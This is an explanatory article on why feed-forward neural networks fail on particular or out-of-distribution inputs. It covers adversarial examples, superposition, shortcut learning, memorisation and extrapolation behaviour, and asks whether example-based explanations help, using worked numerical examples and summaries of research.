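# Why neural networks fail on particular inputs and on unseen data, and whether explanations by example help

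## What is a feed-forward network, and why is it hard to say what it has learned?

A feed-forward neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers in one direction, from input to output. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or the results of a patient's blood tests, and the output might be a score for each possible object or illness. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, but they don't write the rule that connects input to output. Instead, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, until the outputs match the right answers on a large set of examples, called the training data. Such a network can be very accurate and still fail on a particular input for no visible reason, and its developers often can't predict what it will do with a new kind of data.

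### A network small enough to compute by hand

A feed-forward network of n layers computes f(x) = fn(…f2(f1(x))), in the notation of artint.info's online textbook chapter *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks*. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a stack of linear functions is equivalent to a single linear function.

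Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, no biases, and one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of two units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

For the input (7, 4), h1 is 3 and h2 is 0. For (4, 7), the values swap. The pair (h1, h2) is the network's latent representation of the input, the list of numbers that a hidden layer computes for it. The sum h1 + h2 is the absolute difference between the inputs, 3 in both cases, because h1 equals the difference when the first number is larger, h2 equals it when the second is larger, and the other value is 0.

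This becomes a classifier that labels pairs "different" or "same" if we use the sum as the score for "different" and fix the score for "same" at 2. The softmax function converts these raw scores, called logits, into shares that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. For (7, 4) the logits are 3 and 2, so "different" gets e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%. This figure is only a rescaled score, though people often read it as the network's confidence. artint.info describes a network with 512 hidden units and roughly 407,000 weights, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, that got 97.0% of its test images right but in some of its errors gave the wrong digit a share of practically 100%.

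Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For classifiers, this is usually the negative logarithm of the share that the right answer received, here −ln(0.73), or 0.31. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. With a step size of 0.1, one update on the example (7, 4), "different", changes the first unit to ReLU(1.19·x1 − 0.89·x2) and raises the weight on its output from 1 to 1.08. The second unit does not change, because its value for this input was zero.

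| Input | Share for "different" before the update | After |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 4) | 73% | 96% |
| (4, 7) | 73% | 73% |
| (5, 5) | 12% | 40% |

The update lowered the loss on (7, 4), but the simple interpretation of the network no longer holds. The first unit no longer measures a difference, and the network now rates two equal numbers as much less equal. Updates on other pairs would correct the bad answers, but nothing would push the units back toward a form that a person can name, because the loss depends only on the outputs.

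### Why larger networks resist reading

The textbook chapter shows how much a trained network can differ from a readable one, even at this scale. Its task is the rule "if x then y else z", where all three are true or false. A network built by hand can do this with two hidden units: ReLU(x + y − 1), which is active when x and y are both true, and ReLU(z − x), which is active when z is true and x is not. In the trained network, the first unit was instead ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74). The trained network was off by 1% at worst, about as good as the hand-built one, and another run could have given quite different weights. Which unit does which job is also arbitrary. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, points out that swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged.

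A patient reader can still work out what a network with two units is doing. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining Explanations* that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million weights and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations per image. They note that one can always explain such a network completely by listing every weight and operation, but nobody could use that explanation.

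Large networks are hard to interpret partly because of their size and partly because their units do not each represent a single feature, or property of the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to output the absolute value of several features. With 3 features and 6 hidden units, the trained network used the arrangement above, with one pair of units per feature. They then gave a network 100 features and only 40 units. Each unit handled a single feature when the features were usually present, but all the units carried mixtures of many features when each feature was absent from nearly every input. Sharing units works in that case because rare features seldom appear together, so they seldom interfere. However, two latent representations can then resemble each other merely because unrelated features share units. Elhage and colleagues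 warn that this may make similarity scores misleading, which is a problem for any method that looks for similar examples.

They also thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Later work on language models suggests that a fair amount does. Large language models are feed-forward in the sense that matters here. Most are transformers, which pass the text so far through their layers in one direction and produce a logit for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The chosen token is added to the text and the process repeats, so the loop is outside the network. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites reports of up to 34 million interpretable features in one Claude model. It also cites a theoretical result that a layer of width d can compute with up to roughly d² features.

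Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights. They set one weight to zero, recorded where a small transformer's predictions changed, had a language model write a short rule describing those places, and checked the rule on fresh text. In two ordinary transformers, 1.5% and 0.4% of the sampled weights had a reliable rule. In two transformers whose designers had forced nearly all weights to zero, the figures for the remaining weights were 9.6% and 15%, so the weights were easier to interpret, but most still had no reliable rule. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, built one of those sparse models at OpenAI and found that the part needed for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary network of equal quality. The sparse model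 required 100 to 1,000 times more computation, and they do not expect models of this type to become as capable as the leading ones.

### Data like and unlike the training set

Data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different source. The sources can differ in two ways, which call for different remedies.

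Sometimes the inputs change but the correct answers do not. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model built on cough recordings from hospitals and then released as a phone app. The microphones differ, but the correct answer for a given cough is the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a similar example, a vision system that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. At other times the inputs stay the same and the correct answers change. If doctors lower the threshold for high blood pressure, some readings that used to count as normal will now count as high, and a network trained on the old labels will be wrong about those patients even though their data resemble what it was trained on.

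Specialists call a shift in the inputs covariate shift and a change in the correct answers concept shift, though usage is loose. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), for example, reserves the second term for the arrival of new classes. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the existing definition of concept shift breaks down when the old and new data do not cover the same inputs, because an input that could never have occurred before has no old answer to compare with the new one. Explanation by example may reveal that an input is unusual compared with known examples, but it cannot reveal that the threshold for high blood pressure has moved, because nothing in the input has changed.

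A good test score offers little protection against either. Engineers measure accuracy on data they kept out of training. *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that this estimates the error on the population that supplied both the training and test data. Inputs that never occur in that population don't affect the score. Suppose that in every pair used to train and test the small classifier, the larger number came first. A network with only the unit ReLU(x1 − x2) would then get a perfect score. But given (4, 7), it would compute logits of 0 for "different" and 2 for "same", and wrongly call the pair "same" with a share of 88%. Testing it on more pairs with the larger number first would not reveal the fault.

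Real networks show the same weakness. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) cites several studies in which the best models of the time lost significant accuracy in vision, language modelling and question answering when the data differed from what they were trained on. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, observes that a model's limits are generally unclear even to its developers. Even inputs that look ordinary can cause errors. A network with a high test score can still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool it. It can also rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general.

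### Explaining by example and by rebuilding

If the weights are unreadable, people can still try to explain a prediction by relating it to something they can inspect. An example-based explanation points to known examples, usually from the training data. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) divides these into similar examples, which most resemble the input; counterfactuals, the closest examples that get a different prediction; influential instances, the training examples that most affected the model; and prototypes, which represent a whole class or dataset. A reconstruction-based explanation comes from rebuilding the input or its latent representation and examining the result or the remaining error. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) describes an early version that ran the layers of an image network backwards to picture the structures that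 had activated each layer.

The two-unit network has the same latent representation, (3, 0), for both (7, 4) and (103, 100). A search for similar examples in latent space would therefore return the second pair as a perfect match for the first. That accurately reflects how the network represents them, but it would confuse anyone who expected the numbers to look alike. An attempt to rebuild the input from (3, 0) would fail, because any pair whose first number is 3 more than its second fits equally well. The failure would still be useful because it shows which information the hidden layer has discarded.

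Explanation by example is older than deep learning. It grew out of case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old case, reusing its solution, revising it where necessary and storing the result. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) reviewed 1,102 search results and found only 21 distinct systems that paired a neural network with a case library to explain the network. Their standard illustration is a network that predicts house prices without giving reasons. The library explains a prediction by supplying houses with known prices and similar features, with each feature weighted as it is in the network.

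The first such pairs date from 1999. A group at the Korean research university KAIST measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much the prediction changed. In the same year, Caruana and colleagues in Los Angeles explained predictions of death from pneumonia by finding the past patients whose hidden-layer values were closest to the new patient's, which is essentially the latent-space search described above. In the mid-2000s, researchers in Dublin varied the features of a single case, fitted a simple linear model to the network's responses, and used it to decide which features should count in the search. They also tested the retrieved cases on people, which was unusual. Keane and Kenny found fewer than five papers with an adequate user test. Researchers working on deep networks later took up the idea, often without knowing about the earlier work.

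*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) ranks four types of explanation by explanatory power and puts examples last, below logical rules, accounts of what hidden units represent, and scores for the importance of each input feature. Someone shown an example still has to work out which of its similarities to the input mattered.

### Diagnosis, warning and forecast

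Whether that is a serious defect depends on what the explanation is for. One purpose is diagnosis, which means working out why the network made a particular error. If a sorting machine reads a handwritten 6 as a 0 and sends a letter to the wrong town, for example, someone wants to know what to repair. Keane and Kenny show a similar case in which the nearest training images looked like sixes but were labelled 0, so the remedy is to correct the labels.

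A warning flags a single incoming input on which the network should not be trusted. If the cough app receives a recording made on a bad microphone in a noisy kitchen, it should ask for another recording before giving a result. Warning is harder than diagnosis in one respect, because nobody yet knows the right answer for that input. A warning method is also useless if it flags most of the good recordings.

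A forecast is a prediction of what the network will do on a new kind of input, made before anyone has seen its outputs. For example, a carmaker whose pedestrian detector was trained on daytime images would like to know, before the first night drive, whether it will miss people in dark coats or brake for shadows. "It may do badly" is too vague to count as a forecast. Gilpin and colleagues define an explanation as more complete when it lets people anticipate behaviour in more situations.

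Such forecasts are possible, at least on a small scale. One of the sparse networks that Gao and colleagues studied had to close lists in computer code with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was nested. They traced its weights and found that it computed the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long enough list should therefore dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with a single bracket. Long lists did cause this error, both in that network and in ordinary networks of similar ability.

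## Why does a network fail on one input and succeed on a similar one?

A network can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks identical to a person. A copy altered on purpose to cause this is called an adversarial example, but equally puzzling errors occur in ordinary data. Researchers trace both kinds of error to small changes that add up across many input values, predictive features that people can't see, shortcuts, and memorised training examples. These causes overlap, but explanations by example don't help equally with all of them, because usually only errors from memorisation can be traced to a particular training example.

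### Small changes that add up

A model can cope well with random noise and still fail on a deliberate change that is no larger. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Raising every input that has a positive weight by 0.1, and lowering every input that has a negative weight by 0.1, increases the output by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0. If there are two classes and the output is the logit of the wrong one, which started 0.5 below the logit of the right one, the wrong class's probability rises from 38% to 62%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the output by only about 0.03.

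Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this as the main cause of adversarial examples. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With the same weights as above, changing each input by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, would move the output by 5.9. (The real figure is often lower, because weights tend to be smaller when there are more inputs.)

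"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white raised the error to 99%, though people could still read the digits. For deeper networks, the researchers calculated which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss, then shifted every pixel in that direction by the same amount. One network got 89.4% of these images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data, cut that error to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped.

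A deep network of ReLU units, however, is linear only within small regions of the input space, and a new region begins wherever a unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie many regions apart, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The linear explanation assumes that both lie in the same region, so although small changes still add up, the simple sum no longer predicts by how much.

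Another geometric explanation does not assume that networks are linear. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with each photograph represented by 3,072 numbers. They adjusted random noise until a network gave one class a probability above 90%. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of a single class varied in 10 to 20. If a network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, almost any image is close to it, and a small change is enough to move the image into it. Across 18 networks, those whose regions extended in fewer directions resisted attacks better. This is only a correlation, and the figure of 3,060 may partly reflect the starting noise, which already varies in every direction.

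An error of this kind depends on the number of inputs and on the weights. The whole training set shaped the weights, so no single training example is responsible for the error.

### Features that people cannot see

Neither explanation accounts for why training would produce weights that respond so strongly to tiny patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst small change to every input. A feature that is useful but not robust, such as a faint texture, helps the network classify ordinary images but misleads it on altered ones. Training favours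 both kinds equally, because both lower the loss.

To test this, they altered a photograph of, say, a dog very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person it looked like a mislabelled dog. They did the same to the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. In one version they chose the false labels at random, so visible features were almost useless for predicting the label. In a harder version they gave every photograph in a class the same false label. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify normal photographs of dogs as cats, and do worse than guessing.

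Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. The table shows accuracy on normal photographs.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 (Ilyas and colleagues) | Restricted ImageNet (Ilyas and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 (Crawford and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
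| Altered, random false labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Altered, fixed false labels | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

The new networks had learned something from the invisible alterations that also holds for normal photographs. The alterations can carry a little visible information, which may explain a small part of the result with random labels. It can't explain the result with fixed labels, where the visible features point to the wrong answer. The theory also explains why an image made to fool one network often fools others, since networks trained separately on similar data learn many of the same invisible features.

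Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and looked for altered images that fooled the original but hardly affected the copies. They call these adversarial bugs. When attackers could change each colour value by at most 3/255, bugs made up about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network, but at 8/255 there were almost none. Networks trained on deliberately made bugs scored 11.3% and 7.8% on normal photographs, so bugs contain no generally useful feature. After a random mix of flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the network classified 86% of bugs correctly, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept their false label.

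In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful the invisible, non-robust features are. They made one set of images with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, then trained networks on each in several ways. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, ordinary training with labels on the non-robust set reached 65% of the accuracy achieved with the original images. Contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar representations to two versions of one image, reached only 7%. On the robust set, training with labels reached 88% and contrastive learning 78%. They conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that work for one style of training. That weakens the claim that these features are as real as ears and tails, but it doesn't change why a classifier trained with labels goes wrong.

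Explanation by example helps little here. If thousands of training photographs each contain a faint trace of the same pattern, removing any one of them makes no noticeable difference to the network, and a person looking at them won't see what they share. Ilyas and colleagues conclude more broadly that as long as a network relies on such features, no explanation can both make sense to people and be faithful to the network.

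### Features that share units

Other researchers suspect that the cause is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied. In superposition, features share units. Each feature corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of values across the units, and these directions overlap. Suppose the direction for "truck" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 100 unrelated features. An ordinary photograph activates few of them, so they barely affect the truck score. An attacker who activates each of the 100 by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0 to the truck score. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear model, applied to features in a hidden layer.

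In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to fool. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and the networks' vulnerability. They think the experiment with false labels worked because each alteration activated a mixture of useful features that overlap with the target.

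*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test, using small networks and a task in which the true class of any altered input was easy to calculate. When the hidden layer had as many units as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded and closely matched the pattern predicted from the overlaps between features. Attacks also transferred from one network to another in 98% of cases when the data forced both networks into the same arrangement of features, but in only 5% when the arrangement could vary.

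Larger image classifiers gave weaker results. With ten classes and only two units before the output, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary, which seems right.

The evidence from adversarial training is also mixed. Gorton and Lewis found indirect signs that it reduces superposition in ResNet18, a real image network, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that it can either reduce or increase superposition. The estimated number of features fell by up to 60% in tasks with ten classes and rose by up to 100% in tasks with two, and wider networks tended to gain features. In their review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Arora et al. (2026)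 caution that a formula for attacking overlapping features does not show that the overlap causes the vulnerability.

Invisible features and shared units may be two parts of one explanation. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) built artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, so fewer features had to share the same units. But the weak features were 30 times weaker than the strong ones, so the design made this outcome likely. Nobody has yet shown the same effect in a real network.

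Superposition can't be traced to a single training example either, because the way a layer arranges its features depends on how often they occur, and occur together, across the whole training set. Explaining an error caused by superposition requires examining the layer itself.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is often easy to see once someone knows where to look. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so the source of an image was a strong clue to the diagnosis.

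Such studies usually measure performance by the AUC, the chance that a random image with the disease gets a higher score than a random image without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. A rule could ignore the lungs and give every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH, so this rule ranks 73% of the pairs correctly (0.91 × 0.80) and ties on another 25%, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

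The network scored 0.931 on new images from Mount Sinai and the NIH combined. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, where knowing the source of an image doesn't help. On images from a third source, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. A separate network identified the source of an image correctly more than 99.9% of the time, partly from details such as the markers that show left and right.

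The hospitals also differed in other ways, including the age of their patients, so these figures alone don't prove that the network used the shortcut. A further experiment makes it much more likely that it did. The researchers assembled training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each institution. A network trained on data in which pneumonia was about ten times as common at one institution as at the other did better on new images from those institutions than a network trained on balanced data, but it did no better on images from Indiana.

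A network can succeed on one patient and fail on another with similar lungs because of a marker in the corner of the image. It may give someone with pneumonia at the NIH too low a score, and a healthy person at Mount Sinai too high a score. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists other medical shortcuts, including networks that detected a collapsed lung by the chest drain doctors had inserted to treat it, and a case in which knowing which scanner was used was enough to predict hip fractures perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

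Newer and larger models have the problem too. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, then ran several current models on the results. Adding a lung mass, for example, also raised the models' scores for unrelated conditions. The generator may have caused some of this, since radiologists saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 35–50% of the edited images for most conditions. But training on edited images alongside real ones reduced the effect and improved the AUC on new X-rays from other hospitals for five of the six conditions.

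When a network fails because it learned a shortcut, the failure can be traced to a group of training examples. No single Mount Sinai X-ray taught the network to use the hospital as a clue, and deleting one would change almost nothing. If an explanation showed ten similar training images with the same marker in the corner, an attentive radiologist might spot the shortcut. Many shortcuts are harder to see. *Mask of Truth*, a study that covered up parts of medical images, warns that a network may rely on the correct part of an eye scan but still use the wrong feature there.

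### Memorised examples

Sometimes a single training example causes the failure. Suppose someone mislabels (7, 4) as "same" in the training data for the two-unit network that labels pairs of numbers "different" or "same". One training step on that example, again with a step size of 0.1, changes the first unit to ReLU(0.49·x1 − 1.29·x2) and lowers the weight on its output from 1 to 0.78.

| Input | Share for "different" before the step | After |
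|---|---|---|
| (7, 4) | 73% | 12% |
| (8, 4) | 88% | 12% |
| (4, 8) | 88% | 88% |

The network now gets (8, 4) wrong and (4, 8) right, although both pairs contain the same numbers. The mislabelled example (7, 4) explains the error. In a full training run, correct examples nearby would soon fix it, but it lasts where such examples are scarce.

Larger networks have enough weights to fit isolated examples without much effect on other inputs, and doing so can help them on unseen data. Vitaly Feldman observes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that many datasets contain a long tail of rare cases, each appearing only once or twice. If a training set has one photograph of an unusual breed of dog, a network may have to memorise it to recognise the next dog of that breed. But nothing in the data distinguishes a rare case from a mislabelled one, so a network that fits the rare cases will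 also fit the mistakes.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang (2020) measured memorisation in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They define an example's memorisation score as the chance that a network labels it correctly after training on it, minus the chance when it is left out of the training data. If the two chances are 95% and 20%, the score is 0.75. They estimated these chances by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. They found many pairs in which a memorised training image had a large effect on one test image, and the two images usually looked very similar. Removing memorised images lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Their experiments mainly show memorisation helping, but memorising an example does harm when its label is wrong, as with the handwritten sixes labelled 0 that Keane and Kenny describe.

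Memorisation is therefore the best case for explanation by example, because the responsible image exists and a person can recognise what is wrong with it. Finding that image by retraining thousands of networks takes too much computation for most purposes, so researchers often use influence functions, which estimate without retraining how the model's output would change if a training example had slightly more or less weight. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) slightly altered the input images to a network that distinguished roses from sunflowers, to reduce the estimated influence of the three training images that had mattered most. The network could give the same answer for the original and altered images, which looked identical, even though the estimates identified quite different training images as influential.

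## What does a network do on data unlike its training data?

Training corrects a network's outputs only on the training data. On any other input, the network carries out the same multiplications and additions and produces an answer. Researchers have found that these answers become far too confident under some conditions and move towards a cautious guess under others. Networks with the same training data and the same test score can also follow different rules on new data.

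### Straight lines that never end

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. Multiplying an input x by a larger and larger number α moves it away from the origin along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to a region it has left, and it must eventually stay in one outermost region. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, and so do the gaps between logits.

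Softmax turns a steadily growing gap between logits into near certainty. For the pair (8, 4), the two-unit network that compares numbers computes logits of 4 for "different" and 2 for "same". That gap of 2 gives 88% confidence in "different". The pair (44, 22) is 5.5 times as far from the origin in the same direction, and its logits are 22 and 2. With a gap of 20, the probability of "same" is about two in a billion.

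Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that nearly every ReLU classifier behaves this way. Under the mild condition that no two classes have exactly the same input weights within a region, the confidence in some class at αx approaches 100% as α grows, for almost every x. The exceptions are directions in which the logits of the leading classes grow equally fast. The direction of (5, 5) is an exception in the two-unit network, because even (500, 500) has logits of 0 and 2, so the confidence in "same" stays at 88%.

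Adjusting the confidence afterwards doesn't solve the problem. A common correction divides all the logits by a constant. Dividing by 10 would reduce a gap of 20 between logits to 2, but an input about ten times farther out would have a gap of 20 again. Other kinds of classifier avoid the problem. A radial basis function network, for example, scores an input by its closeness to the training points. All its scores shrink to zero far from the data, so every class gets about the same probability.

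The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and a photograph can't be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues tried the same scaling on images of random noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1. When they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, the network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the images.

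They also showed the network ordinary images from other collections and compared it with a second network they had trained to give all ten classes equal probability on noise.

| Images shown to a CIFAR-10 network | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Similar photographs of other classes | 76.4% | 76.4% |
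| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

With ordinary training, confidence was lower on unfamiliar images, but not by enough to identify them reliably. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. The extra training cut that to 12%, but it hardly helped with unfamiliar photographs that looked like the familiar ones.

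### When the straight line is right

High confidence far from the data is sometimes justified. The numbers 44 and 22 are different, and the two-unit network will also be right about much larger pairs, because the absolute difference is itself made of straight lines.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Exactness at Inference*. A ReLU network can extrapolate to any distance if the process that produced the data is piecewise linear and the training data include every bend. Training on the absolute value |x| around zero meets both requirements, but a network trained on only three of a sawtooth's fifty teeth cannot determine where the other forty-seven are.

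Most processes are nonlinear, but a ReLU network extrapolates in a roughly straight line. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units on the function x² between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of about 6 near x = 3, so beyond that point a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. Its error is about x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², which is 1 at x = 4, 9 at x = 6 and 49 at x = 10.

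Networks with other activation functions fail differently. The output of a network of sigmoid units, which level off for large positive and negative inputs, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that is common in transformers, the output followed a straight line on each side. At x = 200 and x = −200, the GELU network's outputs were about 1,100 and 1,180, but the correct answer is 40,000 at both points.

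More data from the same range doesn't fix the network's errors outside it. In a smaller ReLU network, going from 5 to 150 training points cut the largest error against the curve inside the range from 0.40 to 0.05, mainly because the network placed its bends better. Beyond the last bend, it still followed a straight line.

Just outside the training range, a model that only approximates the underlying process may be good enough. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its internal representation matches the process exactly, which is too strict for such data. Their own GELU network followed the curve fairly well as far as x = 6. *Into the danger zone* (2026), a mathematical study of extrapolation, cites growing evidence that networks in scientific computing often generalise much further than pessimistic guarantees imply.

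The architecture can also prevent runaway growth. Many modern networks include layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread, so a much larger input no longer produces much larger values. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks using kernels, which base each prediction on the input's similarity to the training examples. It proves that a single normalised layer keeps the output bounded however far the input is from the training data, on average over random starting weights. Without such a layer, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit.

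Small real networks behaved as the theory predicts. Without normalisation, their outputs continued the trend at the edge of the data, while with it, their outputs soon levelled off. A bounded output is safer for a robot arm than an enormous one, but it can still be wrong.

### Drifting towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, tended instead to approach a single constant answer as their inputs became more unusual. This answer was close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input.

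That constant depends on the loss. For a classifier, it is each class's share of the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes. For a network that predicts a number and minimises the squared error, it is the average of the training labels. If the network also predicts its own margin of error, it is that average with a wide margin.

To measure how unusual a dataset was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The OOD score is the average probability that this model assigns to the right source for examples from the new dataset. A score of 0.5 means the model can't tell the two datasets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Across eight datasets, three losses and several architectures, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the constant as the score rose. The new data included blurred and noisy photographs,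 sketches, skin images from another country and product reviews by other customers.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can be high even when the network handles every image well. This can happen if the new dataset consists only of training-type images with one particular feature, because the simple model can then recognise the dataset easily. The evidence from text is weaker than the evidence from images because the researchers, to make the reviews more unusual, kept only those that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident about their mistakes even on familiar data.

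Their explanation is that a layer responds more strongly to representations that point in certain directions. For example, a unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 gives the representation (6, 8) a sum of 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10. The representation (8, −6) is just as long, but its sum is 0.6 × 8 − 0.8 × 6 = 0. Training aligns the weights with the representations of training inputs, which occupy relatively few directions. An unusual input tends to produce a representation that points elsewhere, so multiplying it by the weights gives a smaller result. The signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases, which don't depend on the input, dominate the output.

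That explains why the outputs become constant, but not why the constant is sensible. When Kang and colleagues set a late layer's representation to zero, leaving only the biases, the output closely matched the optimal constant solution. They measured the shrinking in networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Their proofs supporting the mechanism cover only simplified ReLU networks.

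Adversarial examples are an exception to this pattern. Digits altered to fool an MNIST network had larger representations than normal digits, and the outputs moved away from the constant. The attack probably succeeds by aligning the representation with the weights, whereas unusual inputs usually make the two less aligned.

Another exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it, towards older ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An input can thus be unusual overall and still strongly show a feature that the network uses.

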